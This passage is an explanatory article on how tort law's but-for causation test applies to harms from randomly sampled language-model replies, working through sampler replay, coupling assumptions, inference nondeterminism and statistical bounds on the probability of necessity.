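# But-for causation and probabilistic AI models: proving that a model caused a harm

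## What courts ask about cause, and how a language model produces an answer

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which injured people recover money from those who wrongfully injured them. Under its ordinary rule for causation, called but-for causation, someone's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that conduct. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls causation the "bedrock element" of tort law, common to almost any claim.

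In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over their son's suicide. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), expects causation to be the deciding issue in the negligence claims in that suit and two similar ones. Causation is difficult to prove because a language model generates its output partly at random, so it can give a dangerous answer to a question once and a sensible one the next time. If a claimant says that a safer model would not have caused the injury, it is not obvious that the statement is even true or false, because the safer model could also have given different answers.

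### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence, the most general kind of tort claim, means injuring somebody by failing to take reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, requires a claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A defendant is negligent if they breached a duty of care they owed the claimant. The judge decides whether that duty existed, which is a question of law, and the jury normally decides breach and causation.

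The claimant must connect the injury to the breach itself, not just to the defendant's business in general. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a model whose advice causes physical injury. If the developer carelessly released the model without enough safety testing, the claimant must show that proper testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation.

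That showing has two links. The claimant must first show that the missing test led to the missing safeguard, using familiar evidence such as what the test would have found and what the company did with earlier findings. The claimant must then show that the missing safeguard led to the reply this particular user received, and the model's randomness affects this second link. Ramakrishnan reports law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that AI models are too opaque for claimants to make the connection easily. Randomness is a separate problem from opacity, because the reply would still depend on a random draw even if an engineer understood every number inside the model.

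### The but-for test and the standard of proof

In law, a factual cause, or cause in fact, is something that made a difference to the harm. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, defines it with the but-for test. Conduct is a factual cause of harm when the harm "would not have occurred ...", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*.

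Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks the but-for test into four steps. A court identifies the injury, and then the conduct that the claimant calls negligent. It next imagines the defendant behaving just carefully enough, "changing nothing else". Last, it asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and argues that the car could not have stopped even at a safe speed, jurors imagine the car going slower but keep the road, the pedestrian, the moment and the driver's alertness the same. In Robertson's other example, a man hurts himself by misusing a product, sues over the lack of a warning, and admits that he would never have read one. The judge will probably end his case there, since a warning would not have prevented the injury.

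Both examples concern past events. Robertson insists that the question in tort is always about attribution, never prediction. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would have slept on without the noise, not how often falling shoes wake people.

The claimant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the defendant's wrong was a cause in fact, which means jurors must find this more likely than not. Courts usually read this as a likelihood above 50%. Under the cases in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". A claimant with a 45% case normally gets nothing, although some courts will award damages for the lost chance of a better outcome. The courts in those California cases also accepted that nobody can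 prove causation mathematically, because nobody can be certain what would have happened had the defendant acted otherwise.

The 50% here measures the jurors' confidence. In the speeding case, there is presumably a fact about whether the slower car would have stopped, and the jurors are unsure of it. With a random process, a percentage can also describe the process itself. A model's 40% error rate, for example, doesn't depend on what the jurors know. That rate is evidence, but jurors need a further argument to get from it to a level of confidence about one occasion.

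### Legal cause, and California's substantial factor

Factual cause alone would make people liable for far too much, because the consequences of any act continue indefinitely. Courts therefore also require legal cause, or proximate cause, which limits liability for harms that a person factually caused. Wagner describes this as a normative inquiry that confines liability to harm within the scope of the risk the defendant created. Suppose a chatbot wrongly advises a patient to stay at home, and that night a tree falls on the patient's bedroom. The advice was a but-for cause of the injury, but a court would be unlikely to hold the developer liable, because falling trees are not one of the risks that make bad medical advice dangerous. Legal cause is secondary here because a model's randomness bears on factual cause.

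California words its test of factual cause differently, and the wording goes back to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a California Supreme Court case about the drowning of twelve-year-old Damechie Mitchell. Damechie, who could not swim, had gone to a lake with a friend's family. The friend pushed him out over deep water on a paddleboard, then climbed on and rocked it until it tipped. The jury found the family negligent but found that their negligence had not caused the death. Jurors had heard an instruction that contained the but-for test and used the phrase "proximate cause". The court thought the instruction had misled them into looking for the cause nearest in time, which was the boy's inability to swim. In one experiment the court cited, 23% of subjects misunderstood "proximate cause", some of them taking it for "approximate cause". The court disapproved the instruction and preferred one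 under which jurors decide whether the negligence was a substantial factor in bringing about the injury.

The test changed less in substance than in wording. The Supreme Court of California held that the substantial-factor test subsumes the but-for test, and it quoted a leading treatise saying that the two give the same result in the great majority of cases. The current jury instruction defines a substantial factor as something that reasonable people would regard as having contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. According to the Judicial Council of California, leaving that sentence out may be an error in some cases. It cites a suit in which General Motors was entitled to an instruction on this point because it had evidence that the crash would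 have broken the driver's ankles even without the defect in the car.

The sentence does not apply where two independent forces were each enough to do the harm. Scholars have proposed other tests for such cases, including the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Some authorities outside California have dropped the substantial-factor wording. Garmisa (2021) reports that the Restatement (Third) did so and that the highest court of Massachusetts, persuaded by its reasons, returned to the but-for test for most cases. The choice between the two tests hardly matters in a suit over one bad reply from one chatbot, because in either California or Massachusetts the developer can defend itself by arguing that a carefully built model would have produced the same reply.

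### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and other symbols. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model produces a reply. A neural network takes the prompt and any part of the reply generated so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate part of the program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats both steps until the sampler draws a special token that ends the reply.

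Suppose a reply so far reads "With this symptom you should", and the network gives "go" a probability of 96% and "wait" 4%. In principle, the network always produces the same two probabilities from the same text. The randomness comes from the sampler. A simple one draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks "go" if the number is below 0.96 and "wait" otherwise. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlucky draw can change the whole reply. After "wait", the most likely continuations are phrases such as "until the morning", and a paragraph of reassurance may follow.

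*Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes another way to sample, the Gumbel-Max trick. The program adds a separate random amount to each token's score, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws it still picks "go" 96% of the time, so counting outputs can't distinguish the two samplers. But as Chatzi and colleagues point out, they can pick different tokens when somebody changes the network's probabilities and keeps the random numbers the same. The sampling method therefore matters to anyone who wants to rerun a conversation with one thing altered.

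Operators can also adjust how much chance affects the output. They usually do this by setting the temperature, a number by which the program divides every token's score before converting the scores into probabilities. In the example, the odds of "go" against "wait" are 24 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 576 to 1, and the chance of "wait" drops from 4% to under 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, the chance of "wait" rises to about 17%. At temperatures near zero, the sampler picks the most likely token almost every time.

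Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, "go" would pass it alone and "wait" could never appear. So the 4% depends partly on the system's settings, which a developer could change without touching the network. Removing chance altogether would not solve the problem. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when operators make them deterministic, and if the dangerous token is the more likely one, a temperature near zero would nearly always produce it.

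The random numbers come from a generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With the same seed, model, settings and input, the sampler makes the same draws and produces the same reply, apart from small hardware effects. A different input can change the reply even with the same seed. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and then mentions the sea. When they feed back the question and the reply up to "blue", the model continues with "Thanks for asking" instead. They note that setting the same seed would not be enough to prevent this, because the input now has more tokens. The generator's first number, originally used for the first word of the reply, would now be used for the word after "blue".

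### One evening, two questions

Suppose a user describes a dangerous symptom that needs immediate treatment to a chatbot. The chatbot replies that it can wait, and the user waits and suffers a permanent injury. The user sues, arguing that the developer owed its users a safeguard, such as further training on medical emergencies. The deployed model is the system the user consulted, and the fixed model is the same system with the safeguard. Assume that the bad reply always leads to the injury and that a good reply never does.

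In practice, users sometimes ignore advice, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) observes that causation is already hard to prove in medicine because outcomes are often a matter of probability. The assumption makes the sampler the only source of chance. It also rules out any defence like the one about the unread warning, so the user's case depends only on which reply the fixed model would have given.

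How often each model gives the bad reply makes a difference to the argument, so the example has two versions.

| Version | Deployed model gives the bad reply | Fixed model gives the bad reply | Injuries per 1,000 such conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4% | 1% | 40 without the safeguard, 10 with it |
| Common | 60% | 40% | 600 without the safeguard, 400 with it |

The safeguard prevents three quarters of the injuries in the rare version and a third in the common one. But it spares more people in the common version, 200 in every thousand compared with 30.

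A court might ask how often the fixed model would give this bad reply. An engineer can estimate this by putting the user's question to the fixed model ten thousand times and counting the bad replies, which should number about 100 in the rare version and about 4,000 in the common one. Or the court might ask whether the fixed model would have given the bad reply to this user on that evening. Counting does not answer that directly, because the evening happened only once, with the deployed model.

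The but-for test has an interventional and a counterfactual reading. On the interventional reading, one asks how often the fixed model causes the harm in situations of this kind, which means intervening to put the fixed model in place and watching the results. On the counterfactual reading, one asks what the fixed model would have done on this very occasion, given what actually happened. Wagner draws much the same line between forward-looking causation, the probability that a type of act will cause a type of harm, and backward-looking causation, whether this act did cause this harm given everything the court knows afterwards. According to Wagner, legal systems are interested in backward-looking causation and use the but-for test to assess it. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) makes the distinction in statistics, separating the question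 of what would happen to Alice if she took a drug from the question of what caused an outcome that has already occurred.

Statisticians have a measure for the backward-looking question, called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the harm would not have happened under the fix, given that it did happen without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it for any cause and effect and remark that lawsuits often use it. The condition after "given" restricts the measure to the evenings on which the deployed model gave the bad reply, 40 in every thousand in the rare version and 600 in the common one. The probability of necessity is the share of those evenings on which the fixed model would have given a good reply.

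None of the percentages in the table is that share, and Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone are not generally enough to determine it, even when they come from a clean experiment. The percentages show how many evenings go badly under each model, but not whether the evenings that go badly under the fixed model are among those that go badly under the deployed one.

In a case about a patient and a drug, it is natural to suppose that something in the patient's body determines what would have happened, even if no doctor can detect it. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the random draws made when it replied to the user. Robertson has the court imagine the negligent conduct corrected and nothing else changed, but the judges who shaped that rule had no reason to consider whether "nothing else" covers the output of a random number generator. If the draws stay the same, the corrected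 model would give this user one definite reply, and the claim that it would have been harmless is either true or false. If the sampler draws again, there is only a probability of the bad reply, say 1% or 40%, and no further fact to discover.

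## The counterfactual reading: replaying the same conversation with the same random draws

The counterfactual reading suits language models unusually well because a random number generator calculates their random draws. The generator computes each number from its own previous state. Hardware effects aside, a model therefore repeats its reply when given the same inputs and the same starting state, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that imitates chance events. Engineers describe the simulation in probabilities, but any run repeats exactly from the same seed.

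If the deployed model's reply follows from known inputs, so does the fixed model's. An engineer could load the fixed model, give it the user's conversation, set the random number generator to its state on the evening of the injury, and read its reply. Courts rarely have evidence this good, because nobody can rerun events such as a drive in which a speeding car hit a pedestrian. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes two models running on the same draws as possible worlds in which everything is equal except the model. This is very close to Robertson's instruction to correct the defendant's conduct while "changing nothing else".

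### Infer the noise, change the model, predict

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a general method for such questions. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the equation leaves out. To find out what would have happened on a past occasion, one infers the noise from what did happen, changes the equation in question, and computes the outcome with the same noise.

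Chatzi and colleagues write token generation in this form. One equation is the neural network and the other is the sampler, whose noise is the random draws. If the sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, its equation is:

token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + g(t)

Here p(t) is the network's probability for token t, and g(t) is the Gumbel noise for that token.

In the rare version of the example, suppose the danger depends on whether the next word is "go" or "wait". The deployed model gives them probabilities of 96% and 4%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.04 and −3.22, a gap of 3.18. The sampler picks "wait" only if its noise exceeds the noise for "go" by more than that gap, which happens 4% of the time. The fixed model gives the words probabilities of 99% and 1%, which widens the gap to 4.60.

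Applying Pearl's steps, we first infer from the chatbot's advice to wait that the noise for "wait" led the noise for "go" by more than 3.18. We then change the model, which raises the lead that "wait" needs to 4.60. If the lead that evening was 3.9, the fixed model would have said "go", and the safeguard would have prevented the injury. The safeguard would have made no difference if the lead was 5.2, because the fixed model would also have said "wait". An engineer who has the generator's state can compute the lead instead of inferring it.

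Storing the noise itself would take a lot of memory, because a vocabulary can contain more than a hundred thousand tokens, each with its own noise at every step. The algorithm of Chatzi and colleagues instead stores the random number generator's state at each step, which is only 16 whole numbers in PyTorch, a programming library, and regenerates the noise when needed. In a replay, the seventh token of the new reply is chosen with the same noise as the seventh token of the old one, even if the engineer has changed a word between the two runs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that if only the model changes and the replay starts from the first word, running both models with the same seed is enough.

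Chatzi and colleagues tested this kind of replay on a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model. In the original, a Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and realises that she has lost everyone she loved. They changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original draws, it matched for the whole of the next sentence and the start of another. The plot then changed, and Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. They also collected replies to 2,000 ordinary questions and made two edited versions of each, one with a token replaced in the first half and the other with a token replaced in the second. In both models they tested, the continuations were closer to the originals with the original draws than with new ones.

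Reusing the random draws makes a replay resemble the original conversation, but the ending can still change for a trivial reason. Adding a safeguard might prevent the injury in a replay merely because it shifted some probabilities, as changing the captain's name did. The safeguard would then pass the but-for test, although the developer could fairly call that luck.

### When nobody kept the generator's state

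Without a record of the random number generator, an expert can work backwards from the text to noise that could have produced it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for this, hindsight Gumbel sampling, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. At each position, the program computes the network's score for every token. It draws a plausible winning total (score plus noise) for the token that actually appeared, then draws totals for the other tokens on the condition that none exceeds the winner's. Subtracting each token's score from its total gives its noise. The program then runs the changed model with that noise.

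Many different sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the expert repeats the procedure and counts the results. In the example, the lead of "wait" exceeds 3.18 in 4% of all draws and 4.60 in 1% of them. A quarter of the draws that could have produced the bad reply would also have produced it under the fixed model, so the probability of necessity is 75%. Without the log, the expert can give only a probability rather than a definite answer, but that probability takes account of what happened that evening.

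The experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues are closer to a lawsuit than the story about the captain is, because they changed the model and left the prompt alone. The researchers edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 of the original model's sentences that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre, inferred the random draws behind each one, and reused those draws with the edited model. It placed the museum in Rome in 54.6% of the new sentences and in Paris in 45.4%. If "Paris" were the harmful output and the edit were the safeguard, the average probability of necessity would be about 55%. With only 75 sentences, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the result could not show that the true figure is above 50%.

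They also looked for side effects, using 500 prompts taken from Wikipedia for each kind of change. Editing a single fact disturbed unrelated sentences least, with an edit distance (a measure of how many small changes turn one text into another) of 10–15%. Larger changes could replace one mistake with another. Llama 3 described Richard Joseph Grosh, an academic, as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With the same random draws, a version further trained to follow instructions called him a politician. A different reply may still be harmful, so whoever runs a replay has to check whether the new text would also have led to the injury.

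### Three couplings, worked with the example

The 75% in the rare version depends on Gumbel-max's coupling, which is its assumption about how the two models' outcomes are related when both face the same random draws. Three couplings show how much this assumption matters, starting with the common version. Over 1,000 evenings, the deployed model causes 600 injuries and the fixed model causes 400.

Suppose first that the two models' bad evenings overlap as much as possible. All 400 of the fixed model's bad evenings are then among the deployed model's 600. The fix would have prevented the other 200, so the probability of necessity is 200/600, or 33%.

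If the models' draws are independent, a bad reply from one doesn't change the chance of a bad reply from the other. The fixed model then gives the bad reply on 240 of the 600 evenings (40%) and a good reply on the other 360. The probability of necessity is 360/600, or 60%.

Now suppose that the fixed model goes wrong only on evenings when the deployed model does well. There are exactly 400 of those evenings, enough for all the fixed model's bad replies. The fix would then have prevented all 600 original injuries, so the probability of necessity is 100%.

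The rare version works the same way, with 40 injuries in 1,000 evenings under the original model and 10 under the fixed one. If the outcomes move together, 10 of the 40 injuries would have happened anyway, so the fixed model would have prevented 30 of the 40, or 75%. If the draws are independent, the fixed model repeats the bad reply on 1% of those 40 evenings, an average of 0.4, so it would have prevented 39.6 of the 40, or 99%. If the outcomes are opposed, the fixed model's 10 injuries all fall among the 960 evenings that went well under the original model, so it would have prevented all 40, or 100%.

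| Coupling | Common: prevented, of 600 | Common: new injuries | Rare: prevented, of 40 | Rare: new injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes move together | 200 (33%) | 0 | 30 (75%) | 0 |
| Independent draws | 360 (60%) | 160 | 39.6 (99%) | 9.6 |
| Outcomes opposed | 600 (100%) | 400 | 40 (100%) | 10 |

The new injuries are those the fixed model causes on evenings when the deployed model would have done no harm. In every row, the prevented injuries minus the new ones equal 200 in the common version and 30 in the rare one, so we can't tell from injury counts which row is right. Only the first row satisfies monotonicity, the assumption that the fix never causes a harm that the deployed model would have avoided.

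In the rare version, the claimant's figure is above 50% in every row, so the court doesn't need to hear an argument about samplers. In the common version, the claimant loses on the first row and wins on the other two.

Gumbel-max gives the first row whenever there are only two possible outcomes, because it has a property called counterfactual stability. When the probabilities change, a stable sampler switches from the original token to another only if the other token's probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by less. In the common version, the fix lowers the probability of the bad reply from 60% to 40% and raises that of the good one from 40% to 60%, so a stable sampler never switches from good to bad. The fix therefore causes no new injuries, and all 400 of the fixed model's bad evenings must be among the original 600.

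Calculating from the noise gives the same figure. Before noise is added, the bad reply's score is 0.41 higher than the good reply's with the deployed model and 0.41 lower with the fixed model. The fix therefore changes the outcome when the bad reply's noise is within 0.41 of the good reply's. This happens on 20% of all evenings, which is 33% of the 60% on which the deployed model gives the bad reply.

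Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove the general formulas for two possible replies. Write p for the deployed model's chance of the bad reply and q for the fixed model's lower chance. With shared draws and a stable sampler, the deployed model gives the bad reply and the fixed model doesn't on a share p − q of occasions. With independent draws, that share is p(1 − q). Because the deployed model did give the bad reply, we divide each share by p. This gives (p − q)/p for shared draws and 1 − q for independent draws, which are the 33% and 60% above.

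Over a reply of many tokens, two models can still produce different text from the same random draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested whether sharing draws makes it more efficient to compare models on benchmarks, mainly multiple-choice questions. For closely related models, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy, because the models tended to be right or wrong on the same draws. For very different models, the correlation between their correct answers was essentially zero, so sharing draws made no difference.

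In the common version, the outcome oddly depends on how much the fixed model differs from the deployed one. The probability of necessity may be near 33% if the fixed model is a slightly retrained version of the deployed model, in which case the claimant loses, but near 60% if it is a very different model with the same 40% failure rate, in which case the claimant wins. Which of these models the developer owed its users is a separate question, but the parties would have good reason to dispute it.

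### Same risks, opposite verdicts

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available data cannot determine it, however much there is. Chatzi and colleagues point out that counterfactual text is non-identifiable without a specified sampler, since samplers with the same probabilities can produce different text once those probabilities change. Critics can object to replay on this ground, because two services with identical risks but different samplers could get opposite verdicts.

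For example, suppose there are three possible words. "Wait" is still dangerous, while "go" (to hospital) and "call" (an ambulance) are both safe.

| | "go" | "wait" | "call" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Fixed model | 5% | 40% | 55% |

The overall risks are the same as in the common version. Suppose the sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and gives each word an interval as wide as its probability, in the order of the table. The deployed model outputs "wait" for numbers from 0.35 to 0.95, and the fixed model does so for numbers from 0.05 to 0.45. Both output it only between 0.35 and 0.45, which is 10% of evenings. The deployed model outputs "wait" on 60% of evenings, and the fix would have prevented the injury on 50% of evenings, so the probability of necessity is 50/60, or about 83%.

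If "wait" comes first in the list of words instead, the deployed model says it for numbers below 0.6 and the fixed model for numbers below 0.4. The figure drops to 33%, even though neither model has become safer or more dangerous. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this kind of sampler is sensitive to the arbitrary order in which the program numbers its tokens.

Gumbel-max does not depend on the order. For "wait" to win with both models, it has to beat each alternative in the model where that alternative is most probable relative to "wait". For "go" that is the deployed model, where it is 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 times as probable as "wait", and for "call" it is the fixed model, where the ratio is 0.55/0.40 = 1.38. With Gumbel noise, the chance that "wait" wins both times is 1/(1 + 0.58 + 1.38), or about 34%. The deployed model gives the bad reply on 60% of evenings, so the fix would have prevented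 it on 26% of all evenings, and the probability of necessity is 44%.

A claimant who must show a probability above 50% would win at 83% and lose at 44% or 33%. The example also shows that Gumbel-max guarantees monotonicity only when there are two outcomes. The fixed model says "wait" on 40% of evenings, but both models say it on only 34%. On the other 6%, the fixed model causes an injury that the deployed model would have avoided.

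Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max using a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total wins. If the scores are the network's own and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the network's probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to follow Thurstone's model. Counterfactual stability doesn't single out Gumbel-max either, because other samplers can satisfy it. In the example above, the interval sampler that gives 83% always satisfies it.

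The better reply to the objection is that the developer already chose a sampler and its code is evidence, so a court does not have to choose one on theoretical grounds. Experts would have to read that code closely. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report that PyTorch's default sampler implements Gumbel-max, while Hydari and Iqbal explain sampling with intervals and cite a PyTorch function as one implementation. Once the expert knows the sampler and the state of its random number generator, at most one of the competing percentages could have been right, and the court no longer needs any of them because the replay shows what the fixed model would have produced.

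Physical accidents depend on details that have nothing to do with fault, such as exactly where a pedestrian was standing. A claim about a model can likewise depend on a programming choice that nobody made for safety reasons, though this may seem unfair.

Replay stipulates that the user would have received the same random draws from the fixed model. This might not have happened if a single generator supplied many users in turn. Had the fixed model been running all evening, some of its replies to other people would have been longer or shorter, so it would have used a different number of draws before this user arrived. The user would then have received different random numbers, and the independent figure, 60% in the common version, would be the better estimate. Holding the draws constant is therefore a legal choice about what to leave unchanged. Jurors make a similar choice in the speeding case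 when they imagine the car and the pedestrian meeting at the same moment, even though a slower car would have reached the crossing later, perhaps after the pedestrian had gone.

### Why a hosted model does not replay exactly

Even the right seed may not reproduce a reply from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers let customers set a seed but describe repeatability as best-effort.

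The trouble comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions, and their order depends partly on how the hardware divides up the work.

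According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions changes mainly because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order depends on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy evening and a quiet one. The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, where the sampler adds no randomness. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

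The lab then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the technique.

Deterministic modes are slower. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% of a server's output and proposes a scheduling method that loses less. The slowdown may explain why, according to *LLM-42* (2026), engineers mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification and seldom for serving real users. A claimant should therefore expect that the service ran in its ordinary mode on the evening of the injury.

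A replay also has to control more than batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that even at zero temperature, answers can vary with the type of graphics processor and how a service splits a model across several of them. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the rest of the serving system, including its scheduler and its cache of earlier computations, has to behave consistently too. A replay on different machines a year later could differ from the original for any of these reasons.

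The past reply is still definite. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests would produce the same output, so the remaining uncertainty comes from missing records. Rounding also matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the "go" and "wait" example, a lead of 3.9 is well short of the 4.60 that "wait" needs under the fixed model, so a tiny rounding error would not change the outcome, though it might at a lead of 4.5999. An expert could report this margin along with the result, and rerun the replay with small disturbances to see whether the dangerous advice comes back. However, the margin has to hold at every token that affects the advice, and a long reply has many places where two tokens might nearly tie.

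The expert also needs the rest of the record, because a seed is no help if the chatbot looked something up on a web page that has since changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full input, the sampling settings and the results from any tools the system used, such as a search engine. With these records, engineers can replay an incident or at least approximate it.

### When the two replies diverge

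Shared draws make most sense while the two models are writing the same text. Suppose the deployed model writes "wait" and the fixed model writes "go". The noise for the next position may favour "until", which fits after "wait" ("wait until the morning") but makes little sense after "go". The program can still use that noise to compute the rest of the fixed model's reply, but once the texts differ, the noise has little to do with what happened that evening.

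Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) press this objection in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, using a text-based game. A model meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Token-level noise inferred from the first choice makes "2" more likely in the second scenario, so a cautious choice counts as evidence for a reckless one. If the jungle offers an option that the woods did not, there is no noise value for it, and the researchers had to use zeros in their experiments.

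Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's messages depend on the model's answers. If the fixed model had given a different first answer, the user would probably have written a different second message. A replay that reuses the recorded messages soon becomes a conversation that no real person would have had. This problem doesn't arise for a single question and answer. In a longer conversation, someone has to work out what the user would have written, and the random number generator's log contains no information about that.

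Pona and colleagues propose to carry over the meaning of an action instead of its tokens. Their method sorts actions into categories, such as cautious and courageous, and infers noise consistent with the category that actually occurred. It uses that noise to predict the category in the changed situation, then generates an action that fits. Experts can define the categories, or another language model can find them. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so a claimant's expert could use it without access to the developer's code or the model's internal numbers.

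They tested their method on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT2-XL to write about women where it had been writing about men. Ideally, the person's profession would stay the same. It changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and in 4% with their method. The improvement is large, but it is partly a result of the design, since the method used professions as its categories and was meant to preserve them.

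In a lawsuit, the obvious categories would be dangerous and safe advice. With those two categories and a stable way of choosing between them, the method would avoid the problem of the mismatched words and give 33% in the common version and 75% in the rare one. But the noise that selects a category is theoretical, and no generator produced it on the evening of the injury. The 33% would follow from the choice of method, and nobody could use the developer's logs to confirm or refute it.

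## The interventional reading: comparing how often two models cause the harm

Replaying a conversation requires records that many services do not keep, and the result can depend on a sampler that nobody chose for safety reasons. Failure rates avoid both problems because an engineer can measure them by running the user's conversation through both models many times, without knowing the random number generator's state or the type of sampler. An opposing expert can repeat the measurement and should get the same answer within a known margin.

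Ten thousand runs of each model are often enough, even when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 200 from the deployed model is dangerous, and one in 1,000 from the fixed model. The engineer should then find about 50 dangerous replies from the deployed model and 10 from the fixed one, a reduction of 80% with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 90%. The rounding errors that can spoil a replay matter little here because they are part of the service's ordinary variation.

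Basing liability on how often each model causes the harm is also arguably fairer, because the developer could have improved that rate. A developer adopts a safeguard for its effect across millions of conversations, and can neither foresee nor control the random numbers that one user will receive. On this view, "the fixed model would not have caused the harm" should be read to mean that it would have caused such harm much less often.

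The difficulty is that a tort claim concerns a single injury, and a rate describes many conversations.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects, much as Wagner separates forward-looking from backward-looking causation. Experiments can measure the effects of causes without any claim about what would have happened on a past occasion. Courts ask about the causes of effects, where Dawid thinks some counterfactual reasoning is unavoidable.

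Pearl handles both questions with the same equations, as in his method for inferring the noise and changing the model. Dawid considers this inappropriate, because he thinks researchers have underestimated how hard it is to model the causes of effects. He wrote an article on the problem with the law professor David Faigman and the statistician Stephen Fienberg, and Pearl published a comment on it. Their reply, *On the Causes of Effects* (2015), describes a theoretical challenge for statistics and a practical one for trial courts.

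*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the example of a patient who sues the maker of a drug that was withdrawn over serious side effects. Even with the best possible data on the drug's effects and some very strong assumptions, statisticians can only place the probability that it caused this patient's illness between two bounds. A larger study of the same kind would not bring those bounds together.

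Pearl was more hopeful in his reply, arguing that the bounds can sometimes be narrow enough to meet the legal standard, especially if experts combine experiments with records of what people chose for themselves. Both sides therefore accept that rates limit the probability of necessity to a range but generally don't determine its exact value. They disagree about how useful that range is in court.

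### What two rates can prove about one injury

Write p1 for the deployed model's rate of harm and p0 for the fixed model's. Let b be the share of occasions on which both models would cause the harm. The deployed model causes it on a share p1 of occasions, and on b of these the fix would have made no difference. So:

probability of necessity = (p1 − b) / p1

An experiment can measure p1 and p0 but not b, because any real occasion happens with only one of the models. Still, b has limits. It cannot be larger than p0, since it counts only occasions on which the fixed model does harm. Setting b equal to p0 gives the lower bound:

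probability of necessity ≥ (p1 − p0) / p1

For the upper bound, consider the occasions on which the fix would have prevented an injury. The fixed model is safe on all of them, and it is safe on a share 1 − p0 of occasions altogether. So:

probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p0) / p1

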